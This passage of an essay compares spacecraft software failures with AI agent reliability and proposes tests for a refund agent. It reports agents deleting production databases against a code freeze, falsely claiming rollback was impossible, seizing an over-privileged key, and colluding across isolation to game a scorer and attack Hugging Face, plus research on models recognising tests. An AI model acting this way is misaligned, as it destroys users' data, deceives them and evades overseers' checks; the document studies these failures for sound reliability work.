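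Even on much easier questions, models that usually answer correctly do not do so consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five leading models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but got credit for an average of only 86 percent of families.

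That drop occurred on an exam that concentrates on known weak spots, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in an early trial. Vision accounts for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, below the best models, and Faisal doesn't report how they would do on 16 answers in a row. The exam deliberately leaves out tools and harnesses, so it measures only one component of an agent.

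Changing only the harness can change how reliably a model succeeds. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on all three tries 72.4 percent of the time with one harness and 64.1 percent with another. Some other models did better with the second harness, so neither was better for every model.

Consistency has improved more slowly than average success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found only small gains in reliability. Newer models have since succeeded the latest ones it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the gap between consistency and average success persists in the newer results above. Many published scores cannot show this gap because they come from a single run, a practice that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes.

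Rabanser and colleagues also looked at why runs differ. They set the models' temperature to zero wherever they could. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, so at zero a model should produce the same text every time. It does not, partly because rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic, and that order can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. One different word early on can lead an agent down another execution path. (Reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so some of their variation was ordinary chance.)

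This closely resembles Deep Space 1, where the order in which threads ran depended on what else the computer was running. In both cases, a tester can repeat the same input and get a different path. The agents also tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run, but in a different order.

Even so, these tests provide little evidence about rare failures. By the 3/n rule, an agent that completes a task 20 times without failing could still have a failure rate as high as 15 percent. Most of the evidence about failures that happen once in thousands of runs comes from incidents.

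### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, the live data on which a product runs. The customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, had ordered a code freeze, which prohibits any changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data. He recovered the data manually, and suspected that the agent had either made up this answer or lacked information about the available options.

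Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He announced a separation between development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. These measures change the harness or the permissions without making the model more obedient. The deletion happened because the model acted against an instruction and the harness did not enforce the freeze, which existed only as text in the model's input. The false statement about the rollback came from the model alone. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up data that he could still recover.

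A similar case followed on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

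SmarterX summarizes the chain of events from Crane's account:

1. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when its credentials did not work.
2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume.
3. It looked for an access key and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. Someone had created that key for a small job, but it carried rights over the whole account.
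5. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation or checking whether the volume held production data.

The model caused the second and third steps, and the permissions and the provider's software caused the other failures. As in the DART collision, avoiding almost any one of these failures would have prevented the damage. The backups were also a poor safeguard, because one command could destroy them along with the data they were meant to protect. Crane wrote that this "isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API", as quoted in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. As the injured party, he had reason to stress the vendors' failings, but the sequence of events supports him on this point.

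A test could have revealed this path only if its environment had included broken credentials and a stray key with excessive permissions. Testers rarely set up such conditions on purpose. We also don't know how often agents encounter them in real use without doing harm, so we can't estimate a failure rate from either incident.

### Isolated agents that found each other

The largest incident happened during a test in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity exercise in which each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two members of METR, a nonprofit that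 evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research.

Some of the tasks were impossible, which the exercise's developers had not intended. Agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. All the agents used an internal service whose design did not keep its users apart, and they noticed one another through it. One agent set up a message board there, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours.

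*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for every task. By METR's understanding, this would have been enough to pass. But the agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained their answers. They spent days trying to get around this nonexistent check, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. METR quotes agents that recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

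Here too, the cause was an interaction between broken tasks in the test, a harness that did not isolate the models as it was supposed to, and models that went far beyond what anyone had asked of them to get a passing score. Permissions mattered less than at PocketOS because the agents worked around their limits instead of using access that someone had carelessly given them.

Testing the agents one at a time would have missed most of this. METR found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, in part because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others. One agent's discovery also became available to all, so a path that few would have found alone became common. By contrast, a deadlock on one space probe does not make a deadlock on another more likely. The message board was not a one-off event either, since agents had set up another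 about five hours earlier.

The figures are estimates because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read the transcripts. But the main findings do not depend on exact counts, and they agree with a broader review by METR (2026), which found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to have done so. If that is right, only the impossible tasks and the shared service made the July incident unusual, since agents often respond to hard tasks as these models did.

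### Faults that both kinds of system share

Agents that work at the same time can double-book a room for the same reason that two threads can miss each other's signals, and both agents and threads can act on outdated information. Consistency tests rarely reveal these faults because they isolate each try. Li, Ko and colleagues reset the databases before every try and give each try its own tools, so that no two tries share a record. They do this for a good reason, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also notes: estimates of pass@k and pass^k are valid only if earlier tries leave nothing behind for later ones. But a deployed agent works with whatever earlier runs, other agents and people have left. Isolated tests omit this real condition, just as Earth Observing-1's tests omitted one by simulating a transmitter that was always on.

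Simulated people are also more predictable than real ones. In the same business tasks, the program that plays the customer cooperates, supplies facts when the agent asks and never changes its request.

The tests can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer service test, because an earlier study had found errors such as wrong answer keys in the other 24. Without the faulty tasks, the models had higher success rates and also seemed better at judging when they were right. On Earth Observing-1, a faulty testbed made the main computer reset itself and wasted engineers' time. In OpenAI's exercise, faulty tasks helped set off an attack on another company.

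False confirmations in spacecraft software and in AI agents are similar but not an exact match. Li, Ko and colleagues sorted the failed attempts of 14 models by their most visible symptom. In 80 percent of them on average, and 96 percent for Claude Opus 5, the agent had not recovered from an error message, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked, which resembles the failures on Deep Space 1 and Earth Observing-1 in which the software's record no longer matched the real state.

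But the spacecraft software responded sensibly to a wrong or missing report, whereas the agents responded badly to a correct error message. A second reading would have helped on Earth Observing-1, but it does not help an agent that disregards the first.

Rabanser and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since most of the models they tested coped well when tools were deliberately made to fail. The kind of failure probably explains the difference. They used faults such as timeouts and garbled replies, which often go away if the agent tries again, but an unmet condition in a booking system requires a different plan.

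### Where the comparison breaks down

The engineers on Deep Space 1 found the cause of the deadlock within a day by querying the executive to see what each process was waiting for and then reading the code. Nobody can read a language model this way. After the Hugging Face incident, according to The Decoder, METR said that a proper search for causes would require investigators to rerun the models in similar situations, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they would also train models without parts of that data to see what changes. This might show which training encouraged a behavior, but it would not identify a faulty line of code that someone could correct.

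Asking an agent why it failed does not reliably reveal the cause. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. The list may well be accurate, but a model can write one from the record of the conversation, regardless of what led to the deletion. JPL's press release similarly credited Remote Agent with diagnosing its own bug, although engineers had diagnosed it.

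AI agents also differ from spacecraft software in the inputs they accept. Testers could describe the input to Deep Space 1's planner with 20 parameters, and even that was too much to cover, whereas an agent accepts any text. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways that kept the meaning and found that some models' success rates fell noticeably. They call it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but do worse when a task is rephrased. For testers, this means that an ordinary request can lead an agent onto an unusual path.

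People also attack agents, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent will read. Thread B's signal fell in the short gap between thread A's check and its sleep by chance, but an attacker looks for such gaps and reuses any that work, so a failure rate measured in ordinary use no longer applies. Rabanser and colleagues do not evaluate attacks, and there is no evidence about them in the spacecraft record.

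Finally, a flaw in a language model recurs wherever that model runs. Remote Agent flew on one spacecraft, but a popular model may run millions of times a day, so even a very rare flaw can cause harm daily. The developer soon has many examples to study, whereas the Deep Space 1 team had a single deadlock. The developer can also correct the flaw for all users at once, but by then an agent may already have deleted some customers' data.

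### Models that recognize a test

A language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, which Remote Agent could not do. Remote Agent ran much the same code on the ground as in space, and a difference between the two settings mattered only if it changed the timing or the data. A language model could recognize a test from an invented company name or an unusually tidy set of files, even if that detail has nothing to do with the task.

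The most careful measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use is *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. For each transcript, a model answered up to five yes-or-no questions, which the researchers had chosen to bring out that model's best performance. A model's score is how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Scores ranged from 76 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 89 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones.

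Part of such a score can come from irrelevant cues. All the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models to be real, and which model had written a transcript explained 11 percent of the variation in the ratings. The researchers partly corrected for this. The results also show how well models can judge whether a conversation is real when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted.

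There is evidence that they sometimes do. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only the internal activations of six models, with a score above 70 percent.

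Whether recognition changes behavior is much less settled. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the findings:

- One group altered models' internal sense of being in a test and found that safety-relevant behavior shifted, but by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model.
- Another added or removed reasoning about the test and changed how often models acted covertly.
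- A third did much the same with open models that reason at length and found small effects at most.

These results can all be true, since they concern different models and different interventions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A model can therefore be good at recognizing tests without acting differently in them. Still, an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

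A model can behave worse in a test than in real use, although people usually worry about the opposite. In the July incident, the agents knew that a program would score them, and their worst conduct was an attempt to influence the score. Test results can therefore make a model look better or worse than it would be in real use, and repeating the same test will not correct the error.

### The objection that 1999 was only a bug

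A skeptic can accept all these similarities and still argue that the Deep Space 1 deadlock is almost no evidence about whether a machine's decisions are trustworthy, which is what people most want to know about AI agents. The deadlock was an ordinary programming error. The planner had made a good plan and the diagnosis program worked, but the executive stopped because someone had left out a critical section. Mars Pathfinder, which had no planner, suffered a related fault two years earlier. On this view, such bugs show that concurrent code is hard to test.

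This describes Deep Space 1 correctly but fits the later record less well. CASPER, the planner on Earth Observing-1, once deleted a ground contact from its schedule and another time deleted every scheduled picture. Both were bad decisions by the planner in situations its programmers had not foreseen. The agents that spent days evading a check that did not exist also acted on false assumptions about their surroundings. Still, CASPER's engineers could find the responsible rule or algorithm and change it.

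The other reply is that agents run on ordinary software too, and all three incidents involved faults in that software. A shared service did not separate its users, a key carried more rights than its purpose required, and a development tool could reach live data. Each of these familiar engineering faults let a model's bad choice cause real damage. The spacecraft record is directly relevant to this half of the problem.

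The reply does not address the agents' choices. Better separation of databases would not have stopped Replit's agent from giving Lemkin false information about the rollback, and a key with narrower permissions would not have stopped the agent at PocketOS from searching for one. The reply also does not cover mistakes an agent makes while doing something it is allowed to do. In the customer service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Issuing refunds was part of the agents' job, so even a harness that worked perfectly could have let those payments through.

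## How could an AI agent be tested in the light of this record?

Testers could recreate each kind of flight failure in a simulation of the agent's work and control the timing that the Deep Space 1 team left to chance. An agent that refunds customers of an online shop is a good example because its mistakes cost money.

The refund agent reads a customer's request, looks up the order, checks the shop's refund policy and submits the refund to an outside payment service. A second agent handles complaints and can also issue refunds. Staff can change any order or refund it by hand. Suppose Dana paid $80 for several items and returned one that cost $30. She should receive a single refund of $30, whichever agent or staff member issues it.

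### Why a repeated refund pays twice

When Earth Observing-1 missed the confirmation that a camera cover had closed, its software sent the command again, which did no harm because closing a closed cover changes nothing. Programmers call an operation like this idempotent. A $30 refund is not idempotent, because each one takes another $30 from the shop. A payment service can block a repeated full refund by refusing to return more than the customer paid, but Dana paid $80, so a second $30 refund would stay within that limit. Clearpay's *Idempotent requests*, a guide for programmers, stresses safe retries for partial refunds in particular.

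The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request and reuses for every retry:

1. The harness creates a key for Dana's refund and sends it with the request.
2. The payment service pays $30 and saves the result under that key.
3. The reply gets lost, so the harness sends the same request with the same key.
4. The service recognizes the key and returns the saved result without paying again.

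According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, one version of its interface also rejects a reused key if details such as the amount have changed. But Stripe may delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and a retry after deletion counts as a new request. Clearpay protects refunds for longer.

An agent that checks for an earlier refund before retrying can still issue a second one. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on 25,930 simulated tasks with faults such as lost replies. When an action had gone through and only the reply was missing, the leading models usually checked first and repeated the action in 0.5 percent of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56 percent of runs.

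Li proves that checking cannot solve this unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Suppose the agent gets no reply and finds no refund. The request may be lost or delayed, and the agent cannot tell which. If it always completes a lost refund, it must eventually resend the request, so it will also resend one that is only delayed, and the customer will receive two payments.

Waiting longer helped, but when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule of waiting an hour before checking and retrying still led to duplicates in 16 percent of runs. Offering keys for every action cut duplicates from 28 to 4 percent. Repeating a refund was harmless in Li's simulation, so these rates come from other actions, such as sending emails and opening tickets. They therefore show how models handle uncertainty rather than how often the models would overpay Dana.

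The harness should create the key, because models do not reliably reuse one. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), a small model continued 17 recorded runs in which its code had failed partway. It often gave a repeated operation a new label instead of reusing the old one, and the labels did not measurably reduce harm. Deriving the key from the request's content is risky too. If Dana returns two identical $30 items on different days, both requests produce the same key and she gets only one refund.

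*Mnemosyne* (2026) instead bases the key on the debt that the payment settles. For Dana, the harness could combine the order number with the return number. Both agents would then use the same key for the same return, and a second return would get a new key. A refund an employee makes on the payment service's website may have no such key, so the harness also has to check the order for changes.

The key check can have the same kind of gap that stopped Deep Space 1. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) describes a service that checks a key when a request arrives but does not reserve it. The original request passes the check and stalls, a retry passes the same check and triggers a payment, and then the original triggers a second payment. The service needs a critical section that checks and reserves the key together.

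### Five tests from five flight failures

The table derives one test from each of five failures on Deep Space 1 and Earth Observing-1 (EO-1).

| What happened in flight | Test for the refund agent | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1 missed the confirmation of an engine command | The service pays Dana, but its reply arrives late or never | One refund, and no message to Dana that it failed |
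| EO-1's planner deleted a contact after operators had used the transmitter by hand | An employee refunds the $30 after the agent has read the order | The agent reads the order again and pays nothing |
| Two threads on Deep Space 1 blocked each other after an unlucky order of steps | Both agents and an employee handle the same return in every possible order | One refund, and nobody waits forever |
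| EO-1 relied on a reading that was valid only with the transmitter on | The service shows a refundable balance of $0 until Dana's payment has settled | The agent waits or asks a person, and does not reject the request |
| Deep Space 1's list of asteroids differed from the testbed's | The return period in the policy file changes from 30 to 14 days just before the run | The agent applies the policy now in force, and the log records which version it used |

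The first test needs three versions because, as *RetryBench* (2026) points out, a request that times out may have failed, may still be running or may have finished. Testers should give the agent the same visible replies in all three. An agent that always sends a new request will look good if testers run only the version in which the original request failed.

A fourth version has the service report success without paying. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) injected false information of this and other kinds into simulated retail and airline tasks. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it eventually appeared. The agent saw that evidence before first using the information in only 17 of these runs. Testers therefore need to record what the agent knew at each step. If it had no reason to doubt the success message, the fix is to add an automatic check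 to the harness rather than make the model more careful.

In the test with three actors, suppose each one checks whether Dana has her refund and pays her if she does not. Their six steps can interleave in 90 ways. In 72 of these, at least two actors check before anyone pays, so Dana gets more than one refund. She gets a single refund in the other 18, where one actor pays before the others check.

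Testers can run all 90 orders if the simulated payment service holds each request until the test script releases it. A short program that always tries to pay and always retries can stand in for each agent, so testers don't need a language model.

To protect against changes by staff, a system can reject an agent's action if the record has changed since the agent read it. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) applies this rule to files that several programming agents share. A refund is harder to protect this way because the order is in the shop's database and the money moves elsewhere. The shop would have to reserve the return in its own records before sending the request, and staff tools would have to respect the reservation.

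### Judging a run by the payments

The agent's final message is a poor measure of success. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs in which they duplicated an action. Some automatic scorers also miss errors. Trofimov and Novikov cite a finding that the scorer of τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, accepts a duplicated refund. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), half of the runs in which an agent mishandled a failed action still passed.

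A program should compare every payment the refund agent makes with what the shop owed, because looking only for repeated requests would miss too much. Trofimov and Novikov also studied recorded runs, mostly by older or smaller models, and estimate that agents caused lasting harm in about a quarter of their recoveries from half-finished actions. A search for repeated calls found only 41 percent of the harmful cases, because agents also deleted data or ordered the wrong product.

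Two correct runs may take different paths, so testers should not require one exact sequence of steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests property-based testing, which checks conditions that must hold on every path. For example, an agent that handles returns must never issue more than one refund for the same return, and must issue one for every valid return.

### Testing where the right action changes

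The Deep Space 1 team looked for times at which a new plan would have a different structure, and tested around them. The shop can similarly list the conditions under which the right action changes:

| Condition | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Customers have 30 days to return an item | Day 29, 30 and 31 |
| A person must approve refunds above $100 | $99.99, $100.00 and $100.01 |
| Total refunds cannot exceed the payment | Earlier refunds of $49.99, $50.00 and $50.01 before Dana's $30 |
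| Keys may expire after 24 hours | Retries after 23, 24 and 25 hours |
| Someone may change the order during the run | A change before, between and after the tool calls |

The limit on total refunds depends on the payment, the earlier refunds and the new refund. Choosing values for each separately could miss the case in which the refunds add up to exactly $80. On Deep Space 1, tests of every pair of values missed a failure that depended on three values. For the refund limit, testers know how the three numbers are related, so they can calculate the critical values.

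The agent sees the order only through tool replies, so a change made at any moment between two calls usually has the same effect on what it reads. A run with six calls therefore has only seven points to test, counting those before the first call and after the last. Testers should trigger the change by an event, such as the agent reading the order, rather than at a set time, because the next run may take longer or follow different steps. A payment in progress needs extra test cases because its outcome can depend on exactly when the change happens.

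### Cheap simulations and a faithful copy

Suppose the team picks 40 cases near these boundaries and tests each with three hidden outcomes for a lost reply. Running each of these 120 combinations 20 times in simulation takes 2,400 runs. The team could then run each combination once on a faithful copy of the live system, with the same harness, database and permissions, and with the payment service in test mode.

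The simulation is suited to testing faults that depend on what a message contains, such as a wrong balance. The copy is needed to test faults that depend on timing, load, stored data or expiring keys. The copy should be ready early, because Deep Space 1's most realistic testbeds arrived with little time left to act on their results.

Testers should also send the same requests to the simulator and the copy, including requests involving unsettled payments and rejected refunds, and compare the replies. A faulty simulator can waste effort. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that only had to look up an order's status but tried to authenticate the customer 18 times and ran out of time. The failure was due partly to the simulator's changing credentials and partly to the agent, which didn't need to authenticate and never reported the status it had already found.

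What to retest depends on what has changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model | All tests that use a model, plus the timing tests if the new model requests several actions at once |
| Prompt or refund policy | All boundary cases and a sample of ordinary requests |
| Tool or payment service | The comparison of simulator and copy, then the tests of lost replies, key expiry and changing balances |
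| Harness | All timing, permission and stop tests, first with scripts and then with the model |

Even a small change to an agent can require repeating many tests. For example, if the team adds an instruction to the prompt to resolve complaints quickly, the agent could retry sooner, so the team should also repeat the lost-reply tests.

### What developers do now

Many companies test less systematically than this. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 companies with AI products, in which 63 percent had low confidence that model updates improved their product and about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that human evaluation was the most common method for deployed agents. People can judge whether a reply is helpful, but they will rarely see a double payment that happens only after an unusual delay.

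**Fault injection** means causing failures on purpose. *AgentCheck* (2026) does this with a program that sits between the agent and its tools and can alter the tools' replies in 12 ways. Five agent set-ups passed an average of 86 to 100 percent of tests when a tool failed to run properly, but only 42 to 52 percent when it returned faulty data. A misleading balance may therefore be a harder test for the refund agent than an error message.

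There is also evidence that protections work against injected faults. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted or repeated agents' actions at chosen points. Simple harnesses duplicated the action in 117 of 200 cases, while a harness with full protection never did. A harness that used the keys but did not check the outside system after a crash also produced no duplicates, but in all 100 cases it could not determine whether the action had happened. A shop using it would not refund Dana twice, but could not tell her whether she had been refunded at all. These laboratory results do not show how much fault injection reduces failures in live use.

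**Replay** tests a new model on records of real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, then used the results to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. Where the rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13.

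But for the one model whose forecasts were fixed in advance, replay was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. One form of cheating was 21 times as common in actual use as forecast. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test and live environments, not from changes in what users asked. Agents that use tools are even harder to replay, because a new model may make a request that needs a response that isn't in the record.

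**Simulated users and tools** let developers try many versions of an agent without involving customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank used them to test an agent that handles problems with payment cards. In a later live comparison, the share of cases resolved without human help was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with its predecessor. The new agent also handled more kinds of request, so the improvement cannot be attributed to simulation alone.

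The simulated customers were much wordier than real ones. They used 50 words or fewer in only 22 percent of conversations, compared with 89 percent for real customers. Alcobaça and colleagues also state that their method does not test delays, stored data or the effects of actions. These are the most important things to test in a refund agent.

**Staged release** limits the harm from faults that tests missed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes shadow mode, in which a new version runs beside the old one but customers never see its output. It also describes releases that start with 5 percent of traffic. The refund agent could not pay anyone in shadow mode, so this stage would not test how it handles a lost reply to its own payment.

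A small first stage also takes a long time to reveal a rare fault. If the shop makes 10,000 refunds a day, the new version handles 500 of them. The stage would have to run for 60 days to have a 95 percent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 refunds.

**Stop mechanisms** need their own tests. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six agent frameworks did not always stop actions already under way. The shop should press Stop just before, during and just after a payment, then check what was paid and whether the agent starts again.

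### The AI-planned drives on Mars

In December 2025, Claude helped plan two drives for the Perseverance rover. It studied orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and chose a route with waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. Before sending the drive commands to Mars, engineers tested them on a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, according to NASA. The rover drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10.

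This division of work is a good model for other agents, since the AI proposed a route but could not move the rover. The two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability, because they are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 78 percent. The replica could test only what its engineers had included in it, and a rock too small to appear in the orbital images might be missing. NASA does not say how many proposed routes the engineers changed or rejected.

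The engineers could check the whole route in advance because it was fully planned and the terrain would hardly change overnight. The refund agent chooses each step after reading the last reply, and an employee may change the order at any moment. Its harness therefore has to check each refund immediately before sending it, which leaves much less time to run a simulation or have a person review it.

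### Cost, delay and false confidence

The cost of all this testing is a reasonable concern for a shop whose agent handles $30 refunds. The computing is cheap, at least for short tasks. The 5,040 test runs in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* averaged about 1,300 tokens each. People's time will cost more, as it did on Deep Space 1, but a program that compares payments with debts can do much of the reviewing. A very small shop may still be better off having a person approve each refund.

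The protections also slow the system down. Xu's fully protected harness handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. Even on the slower of two test machines, it still handled three per second, or about 260,000 a day, which is plenty for most shops. More seriously, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when it could not save its records properly. Someone has to resolve these, so the shop should include that work in its costs.

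Testing also delays new versions, and developers may want to change models every few weeks. Simulation can shorten the delay. Nubank produced 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and its new agent took 4.4 days per version, compared with 21.2 for the old one, though the two projects differed in other ways. Tests on the faithful copy will remain slower. A test that waits for a key to expire takes a day unless testers can move the clock forward, so it makes sense to repeat it only when the payment service or the harness changes.

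The concern about false confidence is harder to answer. Tests based on past failures can miss new kinds of failure, and a model may detect that a customer is simulated and behave differently. Managers who see a long list of passed tests could then give the agent more freedom than the evidence supports. Scripted tests of the harness are less prone to this problem because they do not involve the model, but they cannot show whether the model will choose the right refund.

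The shop should therefore base the agent's payment limit on how much the shop can afford to lose, not on how many tests the agent has passed. If the payment service limits the agent to $2,000 a day and an employee reviews the payments every evening, even a fault that nobody thought to test for can cost the shop at most $2,000 before someone has a chance to notice it.
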